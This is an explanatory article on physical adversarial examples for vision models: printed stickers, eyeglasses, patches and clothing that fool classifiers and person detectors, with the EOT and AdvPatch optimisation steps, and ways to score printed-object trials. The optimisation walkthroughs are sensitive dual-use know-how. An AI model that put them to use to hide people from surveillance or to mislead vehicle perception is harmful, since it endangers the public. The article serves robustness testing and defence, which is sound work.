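# Physical-world adversarial examples as tests and training material for vision systems

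## What physical adversarial examples are and why they are used as tests

A physical adversarial example is an object, such as a sticker, a shirt or a painted panel, with a pattern designed to make a computer vision model misread a camera image of it. People still recognize the object correctly. Researchers make these objects to find out where vision models fail, and some researchers use the failures to build models that fail less.

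Most of this work concerns image classifiers and object detectors. A classifier takes a whole picture and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list ("stop sign", "speed limit 45" and so on); its answer is the class with the highest probability. A detector also locates objects, so it draws boxes around them and gives each box a class and a confidence score. YOLOv2, a popular detector of the late 2010s, divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and makes five predictions in each. A prediction consists of a box's position and size, an "objectness" score for how likely the box is to contain anything, and a score for every class. A pattern can fool such a detector by lowering the objectness score or shifting the class scores. Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the pattern has to succeed in every box that might otherwise detect the object.

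An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while people still read it correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits two research groups with independently finding, around 2013, an effective way to make them for neural networks. The method uses the model's mathematics to calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the error, then changes the pixels that way. Random noise does much less damage, even when it is far larger than the designed change.

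### Changing the file and changing the object

In a digital attack the tester edits the image after the camera has produced it, whereas in a physical attack the tester changes the camera or something in front of it before the picture is taken. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) uses this distinction to organise the field. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) divide the longer physical process into four steps: compute the pattern, manufacture it, capture it with a sensor, and let the model process the result.

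The two middle steps lose information. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, cameras add blur and noise, and the angle, distance and light change from one picture to the next. *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study of face recognition by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, measured the loss. Its digital attack on a whole face changed pixels by 1.7 on average, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times as large. A physical attacker also cannot control the background, which a digital attack can alter as freely as the object.

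### The first demonstrations

Before 2016 it was unclear whether adversarial examples would still work when a classifier saw them through a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Without doing anything to help the alterations survive, they printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, cropped out the pictures and gave them to Inception v3, a classifier for everyday images.

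A one-step attack that could shift each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale worked about as well on photographed printouts as on the digital files. The classifier was right on 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of their printouts, against 79.8% of clean printouts. A finer attack, which takes many small steps towards the class the model rates least likely, cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on printouts. With a limit of 4 instead of 16, the finer attack had almost no effect on printouts, where accuracy was 75.8% against 76.8% for clean ones. Ranking the attacks by their results on digital files would therefore have reversed their order on printouts.

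Small changes can survive printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes perturbations with limits of 2 to 16 that often reduced accuracy on photographed printouts to zero. The attack computed them from the model's predictions on the photographs instead of on the files. The experiment used only six images, but it suggests that when small changes fail after printing, it is more because the attack ignored the printer than because the changes were small.

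Sharif and colleagues had meanwhile given up on small changes. They printed patterned eyeglass frames for about $0.22 a pair, and three of the researchers wore them in a room without exterior windows. The face recognition models failed to identify the wearer in at least 80% of the images. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable, with success rates between 16% and 100% depending on the wearer and the target.

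In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph. Without the stickers, the classifier labelled the sign correctly in every frame. These figures became famous, but the researchers had built the classifier themselves, for 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped more loosely, the attack's success rate averaged 70%. They also did not attack a detector in that paper, although a car would need to find a sign before classifying it.

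*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts a dispute over whether physical attacks would work outside a laboratory. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that realistic changes of view defeat them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) countered with a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier consistently labelled a rifle from different viewpoints. This worked because the paper's method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises a pattern for its average effect over many random changes of view. Lu and colleagues then showed that leading detectors still recognised the stickered stop signs.

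*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes an attack that hides people from a detector, YOLOv2. People are a harder target than stop signs, which all look alike, because they differ in clothes, pose and size. The attack uses a pattern for a board about 40 cm square, computed to lower YOLOv2's highest objectness score in images of people. On test images with the pattern pasted in, the detector found 26% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise instead, it found 87%, so the loss was mostly due to the design and only slightly to covering part of the body. For the printed board, the paper gives no detection count, only video footage and the judgement that it worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right position.

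### Forms, goals and what the tester knows

Thys and colleagues' board is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern confined to one region. An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface, as clothing or vehicle paint does. Textures on clothing have to allow for body pose and folds in the cloth. Adversarial examples can also use light instead of print. The examples in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) include textures projected onto traffic signs and laser patterns that a trained program aims in real time. *Adversarial camera stickers* proposes putting dots on the lens, which leaves the scene unchanged. Thermal cameras require other materials, such as heated bulbs and infrared clothing.

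The physical form of an adversarial example determines what a test result applies to. A result from a patch on a flat board is weak evidence about a pattern on a jacket, and a projected pattern can appear and disappear within seconds.

The simplest goal is misclassification. It may be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts, or targeted, where the model must give one particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks are generally harder, as Sharif and colleagues' uneven impersonation results illustrate. Detectors also face hiding attacks, which make a real object go undetected, and appearing attacks, which make the model report an object that is not there. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) note that appearing attacks could flood a surveillance system with false detections and distract its operators. They also note that hiding a person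 in one frame may achieve very little if the system recovers the person's identity over time.

A test result also depends on what the tester knows. In a white-box attack, the tester has full knowledge of the model and computes the pattern against it. In a transfer attack, the tester takes a pattern computed on one model and uses it against another whose details are unknown. An adaptive attack targets the model together with its defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attacker designs the adaptive attack after the defence is completely specified, and redesigns it if the defence changes.

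NIST concedes that giving the attacker full knowledge of the system is a very strong assumption, but defends it as the way to test a system against the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add the old rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public, because designs do not stay secret. A transfer attack instead measures how well a pattern computed against one model works on others. Thys and colleagues' patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different architecture. That result is evidence about the patch, not about how robust Faster R-CNN is, because a patch computed against that detector might have worked well.

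### Why a limit on pixel changes does not describe a sticker

Digital tests usually let the attacker alter every pixel, but no pixel value by more than a small amount epsilon, for example 4/255. Carlini and colleagues write the resulting measure of robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* the size of its error. *D* measures the distance between the original and altered images, in this case as the largest change to any pixel value. For each image, we take the largest error that any alteration within the limit can cause, then average these errors over all images. The limit is meant to ensure that the correct label stays the same. People still recognise a stop sign when its colours shift by 4 steps out of 255, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

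A sticker breaks the rule that no pixel may change by more than a small limit, such as 4/255. Printed adversarial eyeglass frames, for example, covered about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel face image. They changed about 3,300 pixels by as much as the printer allowed and left the other 47,000 or so unchanged. White tape on red paint can change a pixel's green and blue values by more than 100 out of 255, many times the limit, yet drivers can still read the sign. A model that withstands all changes up to 4/255 is therefore not guaranteed to withstand tape.

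Raising epsilon enough to allow the tape does not fix the measure, because the limit applies to the whole image and would then let the attacker wipe out the picture. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the one-step attack with an epsilon of 128 made images unrecognisable even to people.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, propose a definition that fits objects better. They write the image that reaches the model as

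$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c)$$

where δ is the computed pattern, *M* the manufacturing step, *R* the capture by a sensor and *c* the conditions at that moment, such as light and distance. In place of a limit on pixels they put a limit on how unnatural the result looks to people. This is the right idea, though they leave open how to measure naturalness, and that is the hard part. In practice testers fix something they can check with a ruler: the outline of a pair of glasses, a few strips on a sign, a board of a given size. A claim of robustness to physical attack means little without those particulars and the range of conditions *c* that the test covered.

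Researchers disagree about how useful the pixel limit still is. Carlini and colleagues accept that it matches real threats poorly, but value it because it is precise and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes the security case for the standard rules as weak and suggests presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning in general. Both positions imply that anyone worried about stickers should test with stickers.

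### Measuring, hardening, and the trouble with failed attacks

The first use of these objects is measurement. An ordinary test set shows how a model performs on typical pictures, but Thys and colleagues observe that it usually contains nothing designed to mislead the model. Adding more ordinary pictures may do little to reveal rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion cases, so a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attack is a deliberate search for such faults, which makes it useful even where a real attacker is unlikely. Carlini and colleagues doubt, for example, that anyone has much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread signs. An attack can show that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary traffic would produce one.

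The second use of physical adversarial examples is to make models harder to fool. A developer can add the examples that fooled a model to its training data, as in adversarial training, which recomputes the attacks as the model learns. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising remedies, along with certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output. It also warns of drawbacks, including lower accuracy on ordinary images with adversarial training. With either remedy, the developer then has to test the new model.

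One successful attack shows that a model can fail, but an unsuccessful attack does little to show that it can't. The formula above uses the worst alteration within the limit, while a real attack finds only the worst of those it tries, so the true error is at least as large as the measured error and may be much larger. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

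The early demonstrations include two examples. One of Sharif and colleagues' three wearers could not fool one of the models at all with the standard frames, but he escaped recognition 80% of the time with frames that covered 10% of the image. And while Lu and colleagues were reporting that detectors withstood the stickered stop signs, Eykholt and colleagues were successfully extending their method to the YOLO detector.

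Defences can also make tests misleading. Some scramble the signal that standard attacks use to decide how to change the pixels, so those attacks fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows this can look for them another way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen defences from leading conferences. The researchers who proposed the defences had all tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, but their evaluations were incomplete. No single strategy broke all thirteen, which suggests that a fixed set of attacks is not enough for a safety test.

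A physical object can fail for even more reasons that have nothing to do with the model. The printer may have dulled the colours, or the light may have been wrong. Thys and colleagues found that in the cases where their patch did not hide the person, it was off the centre of the body.

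## How a printable test pattern is computed

The standard way to compute a pattern for printing, expectation over transformation (EOT), came out of a dispute in July 2017 over whether changes of view defeat physical attacks. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks posed little threat to self-driving cars. They computed a separate alteration for each of 100 stop sign photos, printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. With an attack that takes many small steps, the YOLO detector found 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 m, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 m, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one run, it reported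 a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right. They reasoned that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still stop.

This evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 m the detector missed most of the unaltered prints too, so the attack had few detections to prevent. Lu and colleagues also admitted that their attack wasted effort on parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. Greater distance did not always help the detector, since one coarser kind of pattern, computed against a sign classifier, did more damage at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. They left open whether anyone could make an example that works from most views.

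Athalye replied the following week in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A classifier labeled an altered photo of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the photo by a factor of 1.002 restored the right answer. Athalye then rescaled the image at random while computing the alteration, which produced a single image that fooled the classifier at every chosen scale. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* extended the method to solid objects under the name Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). In 100 photos of a 3D-printed turtle designed to pass for a rifle, the classifier answered "rifle" in 82 and "turtle" in 2. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photos.

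By December, three of the four sceptics had made adversarial stop signs themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised one pattern over frames from 12 videos, printed it and stuck it on a real sign. With trees in the background, the detector Faster R-CNN found the sign with the brighter version of their most extreme pattern in 1 of 35 frames, and a smaller ordinary sign in 29 of 35. With sky in the background, it found the patterned sign in 22 of 65 frames and the ordinary sign in 20 of 61, so the pattern made no difference there. Milder patterns worked only occasionally, and patterns confined to part of the sign mostly failed. The three concluded that a detector's search for boxes is a kind of natural defence. Any such defence was weak, since Thys and colleagues hid people from a detector with a patch that covered only part of the body.

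### The EOT objective

An ordinary attack optimises for one fixed image, whereas EOT averages over many versions of it:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here *x* is the original image or surface texture and *x'* is the altered one. *T* is a probability distribution over possible changes, such as rotations, shifts and changes of light, and *t* is one change drawn from it. *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to *y*<sub>adv</sub>, the wrong class the tester wants, and 𝔼 is the average over all draws of *t*. The distance *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original after the same change, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the pattern. For a solid object, *t* also wraps the flat texture around the 3D model and renders a picture of it from some angle.

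The program can't average over every possible view, so it averages over a sample. For the 3D objects, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* used 40 renderings per step, at least 8 of them new.

A toy example with invented numbers shows what averaging does. Suppose a tester has two candidate patterns for hiding a person from a detector. The table gives the detector's confidence that a person is present, so lower is better for the attack. The detector reports a person when its confidence is 0.5 or above.

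| View | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Front, 3 m | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| From 45° to one side, 3 m | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Front, 10 m | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Suppose pattern A hides a person only from the front, one view out of three, while pattern B works less well from the front but hides the person in all three views. Optimizing for the front view alone would produce A. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the average result across views, would produce B.

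The result depends on *T*, which the tester chooses. If 80% of the sampled views were from the front at 3 m and 10% were from each of the others, A would average 0.21 and B 0.32, so EOT would select A. A pattern can also have a good average but fail from one view. A third pattern that scored 0.01, 0.01 and 0.90 would average 0.31 and beat B under equal weights, although the detector would find the person every time from 10 m.

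Adding views to *T* widens the range in which a pattern works, but a wider range usually requires a larger change to the object. EOT doesn't guarantee that the pattern will work outside that range. For the turtle, *T* included every rotation, brightness from half to double, and errors of up to 30% in the strength of each colour. But the simulated camera distance only went from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas the sceptics had tripled the distance in their test. The turtle was therefore much stronger evidence against their objection about angles than against their objection about distance.

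### One step of the optimisation

A patch for hiding people has no original that it must resemble, so the tester can drop the term *d* and limit the size of the patch instead. The patch also has to work on people in general, so the average runs over photos as well as transformations. Thys and colleagues' method, which later papers call AdvPatch, amounts to

$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\max_i s_i(x, t(p))\right] + \alpha L_{nps}(p) + \beta L_{tv}(p)$$

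where *p* is the patch, *x* a photo, *t* a random transformation and *s<sub>i</sub>* the detector's objectness score for box *i* once the patch is in the photo. The two terms on the right concern printing. The patch starts as random pixels, and the program then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of photos in which the detector has already drawn boxes around people, and choose a fixed position for the patch in each box.
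2. Rotate the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, change its size, brightness and contrast at random, add noise, and paste it in.
3. Run the detector on the photos.
4. Take the highest objectness score in each photo and add the printing terms. The total is the loss.
5. Calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and shift the pixels in the direction that reduces it.

The detector stays fixed and only the patch changes, which is the reverse of ordinary training. Every operation between the patch and the score must be differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a tiny change in one pixel would alter the score. Because the detector draws the boxes, the tester needs no hand-labelled photos and can use footage from the place where a camera will stand.

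A patch's effectiveness depends heavily on which score it is designed to lower. Thys and colleagues tried three options. The detector still found 26% of the people when the patch was designed to lower the objectness score, 39% when it was designed to lower the product of that score and the "person" score, and 78% when it was designed to lower the "person" score alone. Lowering the "person" score tends to make the detector assign the person to another class. One of the patches that used the product looked like a teddy bear, which is another of the detector's classes.

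### Colours a printer can make, and smooth patterns

The non-printability score measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p_{patch} \in p} \; \min_{c \in C} |p_{patch} - c|$$

For each pixel of the patch, the program finds the nearest colour in a list *C* of printable colours and adds the distance between the two colours to a running total. A patch with only printable colours scores zero.

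*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* instead treats the printer's errors as one more random transformation in the optimisation, which suits a printer whose colours vary from one print to the next. A third method is to print sample colours on the actual fabric, see how they come out, and correct the digital colours to match.

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

$$L_{tv} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{v^2 + h^2}$$

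For each pixel, *v* is its difference from the pixel below and *h* is its difference from the pixel to the right. A plain grey square scores zero and random noise scores high. Without this term, the optimisation can settle on fine speckle, which a camera blurs away at a distance. The sceptics' coarse patterns did better at 1.5 m, which fits this explanation.

The smoothness term can strengthen an attack even when the patch is never printed. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the term and retested their patch on digital images. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which summarises a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds and classes, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Without the term, the mAP of Faster R-CNN rose from 29.3% to 37.8%. The mAP of two other detectors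 changed by less than 1.5 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

### From a flat board to sewn clothes

AdvPatch treats the pattern as a flat square that always faces the camera. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule for its size, which is that each side is 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. A box 100 pixels wide and 240 high has a diagonal of 260, so the patch is 52 pixels across. A flat square facing the camera is a fair model of a board that someone holds up but a poor model of a shirt, because only a slice of the patch is visible when the wearer turns.

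Covering the shirt with copies of the patch does not solve the problem, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how much this weakens the patch on digital images, using average precision (AP), the single-class version of mAP. The whole AdvPatch cut YOLOv2's AP for people from 1.0 to 0.352. With squares cropped at random from a tiling of the patch, AP was 0.827, not far below the 0.963 for a texture of random colours.

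AdvTexture, the method Hu and colleagues developed, optimises a small unit that repeats like wallpaper, with its left edge running into its right edge and its top into its bottom. At each step the program picks a window at random, sometimes across the join between copies, and optimises whatever is in it, so every part of the fabric has to work by itself. A neural network that can draw patterns of any size turns the unit into a texture, and a tailor can make any garment from the printed cloth. Random squares of this texture lowered the detector's average precision (AP) to 0.362, almost as low as the whole AdvPatch did. When Hu and colleagues optimised the repeating pixels directly, without the network, AP fell only to 0.664.

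AdvTexture still computes its pattern on flat squares. Hu and colleagues considered rendering a clothed 3D body instead, but thought that existing software modelled the movement of cloth too poorly. A year later, a team with some of the same members used this approach in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023). Their method, AdvCaT, renders a person in a T-shirt and trousers from many angles, places each image on a background photo and adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's confidence in the box that best matches the person. It samples an angle more often if the detector is still confident there, which helps against the concealed bad view in the toy example.

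The hard part was simulating the cloth. A T-shirt starts as flat pieces, and parts that touch on the body, such as the side edges of the front and back, lie far apart on the printed sheet. If the program stretches the sheet to imitate creases, bits of the back turn up on the sleeves. AdvCaT therefore uses a second map in which the pieces join as they do on the body. It distorts the pattern on that map and then looks up the colours on the printable sheet. It also bends the 3D body model. Most of the attack's strength in the real world came from simulating the cloth. Clothes made this way fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of test images, compared with 19.27% for clothes optimised without the distortions and 0% for clothes with random camouflage.

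Sewing introduces another error, because a seam may end up a centimetre or two from its position in the digital design, and bodies differ in shape. Zhang and colleagues prepare for this with position jittering. They optimise a texture slightly larger than the garment needs and, at each step, cut a garment-sized window from it at a random position. They then print the central window. With their setting of 10%, a garment texture 1,000 pixels wide comes from one 1,100 pixels wide, so the optimisation covers shifts of up to 50 pixels either way. In digital tests, shifting the texture helped the detector most when the optimisation had included no jittering.

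### How the tester's choices set the difficulty

A larger pattern can fool a detector more often. Hu and colleagues made a dress, a T-shirt and a skirt from the same AdvTexture fabric. The dress fooled YOLOv2 in 89% of images on average, the T-shirt in 77% and the skirt in 29%. The skirt is therefore a much easier test for a model than the dress. Larger patches can also overcome some defences that stop smaller ones.

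A pattern is also harder to compute the more images it has to work on. Lu and colleagues found that tiny changes were enough to hide a stop sign or a face in a single photo. They then computed one pattern for 60 images of one person's face. With small changes, the face detector missed the face in all 60 images but found it in 16 of 20 new ones. With large changes, it found the face in only 1 of the 20. The small pattern was overfitted to the images used to compute it, much as a model can memorise its training data, so results on those images are weak evidence of how well an attack works.

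A pattern for a whole class, such as all people, is even harder to compute, because it must work on different bodies and clothes as well as from different angles. In preliminary experiments, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* found that patterns designed to work on many images did not automatically keep working when the view changed. Computing a wearable pattern for the general public requires averaging over bodies and clothes as well as views, while the turtle required averaging only over views.

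The tester may also require the pattern to look natural. AdvCaT restricts the texture to blotches in a few camouflage colours, and the optimisation moves the blotches around. When Hu and colleagues gave the optimisation more freedom, the attack became stronger but the pattern looked less like camouflage. They asked 93 people to rate pictures of T-shirts from 1 to 7 for naturalness. One AdvCaT shirt averaged 4.89, against 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary ones. Few papers test naturalness on people. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness*, list 26 papers on physical attacks from 2020 to 2022. Thirteen claimed a natural or stealthy look, but only four of those had tested it this way.

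Camouflage remains popular, and in *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) build it from small tiles. They optimise the tiles' patterns and arrangement using rendered views that vary in angle, distance, light and background. They report an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

The tester's most important choice is perhaps which model to optimise the pattern on. An AdvCaT texture optimised on Faster R-CNN fooled that detector in 99% of digital images and the closely related Mask R-CNN in 92%, but YOLOv3 in only 23%. A texture that Hu and colleagues optimised on YOLOv3 itself fooled it in 95%, so the 23% rate was not due to greater robustness.

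Much of the 2026 work tries to close this gap. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that patches transfer badly when they attack only one of a detector's outputs, because the other outputs can compensate. The paper's loss function lowers the confidence scores and pushes the boxes away from the person. A third term is meant to get more boxes deleted in the last stage of many detectors, which removes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. But the formula penalises overlap, so minimising it would move the boxes apart and fewer would be deleted. This stage also always keeps the highest-scoring box, so it cannot hide a person by itself. If the term helps, it is probably because it also includes the confidence scores, so minimising it lowers them further.

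Zhu and colleagues instead optimise one patch on two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and adjust each detector's weight during the optimisation. On SSD, which was not used in the optimisation, the patch cut mAP to 32.1%, compared with 37.5% for an AdvPatch optimised on YOLOv5 alone and 52.1% for a plain white square. This gain did not carry over to every unseen model. When they optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD and tested on Faster R-CNN, mAP was 33.9%, no improvement on AdvPatch's 33.6%. Adjusting the weights contributed at most 0.4 points on any detector. All these figures come from digital images. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed them on vehicles and people, but they give no success rate for those trials.

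## Trials with printed objects and how they are scored

A few photographs of a printed patch fooling a detector show that the patch can work, but not how often. To measure that, a tester runs a trial, which consists of a planned series of pictures of the object with and without the patch and a rule for counting the model's mistakes. Seemingly minor choices, such as the confidence threshold, can change the result by tens of percentage points.

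### From the printer to the count

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) was the first public dataset of printed adversarial patches photographed in everyday places. The researchers used EOT to compute 60 patches, each designed to make one of three detectors report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. They printed the patches on matte card with the same printer, each 10 inches (25 cm) across. Twenty volunteers were given three patches each and photographed them with their phones in at least five public places, varying the distance, angle and setting. They took 1,011 photos in total.

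The researchers then marked the position of the patch in every photo. Nobody had measured the camera angle, so three annotators judged it by eye, and all three agreed on about 70% of the photos. The card was bent in about a quarter of the photos.

A patch counted as a success if the detector drew a box on it with a confidence above 0.30 and an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.10. The researchers ignored any box more than twice the size of the patch, because it might belong to a real object, such as the bench the patch was lying on.

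In a trial with a moving camera, the tester also has to decide which video frames to count. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a frame every half second, from the moment the patch becomes visible at about 30 m until the car passes it. That gives 8 to 12 frames per run.

A trial with a printed object includes all the hazards that *AdvScene* (2026) lists for a physical patch, from printing to sensor noise, each of which a simulation has to model separately. The trial also includes folds in the fabric and anything else that nobody thought to model.

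Printing alone can change a pattern a great deal. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. They then restricted the optimisation to colours the printer could make and tested the patches in simulated aerial views. The printable patches were clearly stronger than patches using a standard digital palette against three of six models that label every pixel of a scene, but weaker against two of four detectors. Testers therefore can't account for printing by applying a fixed reduction to the digital result.

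Real trials are hard to repeat. Wei and colleagues note that printers differ, clothes are difficult to standardise and nobody can keep outdoor conditions constant.

### The scores, with a worked example

Suppose a tester photographs each of five people in three shirts, one plain, one with a random pattern and one with an adversarial pattern. The invented numbers below are the detector's confidence in its best box for each person. The detector reports a person when its confidence is 0.5 or above.

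| | Plain shirt | Random pattern | Adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Person B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Person C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Person D | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Person E | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | – | 25% | 75% |
| Attack gain | – | 20 points | 60 points |
| AP at IoU 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

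The false negative rate is the share of people that the detector misses. With the adversarial pattern, it misses B, C, D and E, so the rate is 80%.

For a hiding attack, Shrestha and colleagues' definition of the attack success rate (ASR) counts only objects that the detector finds without the pattern:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{objects found without the pattern but missed with it}}{\text{objects found without the pattern}}$$

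The detector finds A, B, C and D in plain shirts and misses three of them in adversarial shirts, so the ASR is 75%. Dividing by all five people instead would give 80%, because it would count person E as a success for the pattern even though the detector also missed E in a plain shirt. Identical photos can therefore produce different success rates, depending on the denominator. If the detector had found nobody in a plain shirt, the ASR would be undefined, not zero.

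Attack gain is the failure rate with the pattern minus the failure rate without it, here 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. Subtracting the random pattern's 40% failure rate instead gives 40 points, the part of the gain due to the pattern's design.

Average precision (AP) at IoU 0.5 takes more work. A box is correct if its IoU with a person's true box is at least 0.5. A box of exactly the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side just passes, because the overlap is 2/3 of a box and the two boxes together cover 4/3. The program sorts all boxes by confidence and goes down the list. Each time it reaches a correct box, it calculates the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Then

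$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{j \ge k} P_j$$

where *n* is the number of people and *P<sub>j</sub>* is the precision at the *j*-th correct box, or zero if the detector never draws one. The maximum is a convention that stops precision from rising further down the list.

Suppose the detector also mistakes a coat stand for a person in every series, with a confidence of 0.55. With the adversarial pattern, the list is A, coat stand, B, C, D, E, and the precisions are 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. The convention raises the middle three to 5/6, so AP is (1 + 4 × 5/6) / 5 = 0.87.

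AP has hardly fallen, although a system using this detector would now miss four people out of five. This is because AP depends on the order of the boxes, and boxes with low confidence still count. If the tester deleted every box with confidence below 0.5 before calculating AP, AP would be 0.80 for the plain shirts and 0.20 for the adversarial ones. Testers should therefore report any such cut-off with the AP result.

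### How thresholds and frames change the result

If the detector in the example used a confidence threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5, it would find all five people in plain shirts and miss only D and E in adversarial shirts. The ASR would fall from 75% to 40% on the same photos.

Real detectors can be even more sensitive to this choice. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares attack success rates at several thresholds. Against YOLO11s, the rate rose from 67.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. Against GDINO-Tiny, which detects objects that the user names in words, it rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. The threshold can also change which detector looks more robust. Attacks succeeded less often against GDINO-Tiny than against YOLO-World, another detector of this type, at 0.1 (4.5% and 11.1%), but more often at 0.2 (29.3% and 16.8%). It makes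 sense to test at the threshold the deployed system uses, and a tester who doesn't know it can report results at several.

The choice of frames has a similar effect. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign with a pattern on it, and a tester keeps one frame every 3 m, from 30 m down to 3 m. The detector misses the sign in the six farthest frames and finds it in the four nearest. The ASR is 60% over all ten frames, 100% for those at 15 m or more and 0% for the rest. If the tester took frames at equal time intervals and the car braked as it approached, more frames would be close to the sign and the ASR would be lower. A per-frame rate also doesn't show whether the detector found the sign early enough for the car to stop, so the tester should report results by distance.

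### The two controls

A trial needs pictures of the object with and without the pattern, taken from the same positions. Without the unaltered pictures, the tester can't tell whether the pattern caused a failure or the detector simply fails at that distance. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the detector failed on most of the unaltered stop signs at 1.5 m. Shrestha and colleagues took paired photographs of model vehicles, with and without the printed pattern, and didn't move the camera between them, which kept the light and exposure the same within each pair.

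The other control is a random or plain pattern of the same size, which shows how much damage comes from just covering part of the object. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated views, the detector YOLOv8n missed 4.1% of the vehicles it had previously found once they carried an optimised patch, and 3.7% once they carried an ordinary design of the same size. About nine-tenths of the apparent success therefore did not depend on the optimisation. At night, a random texture alone may defeat a detector.

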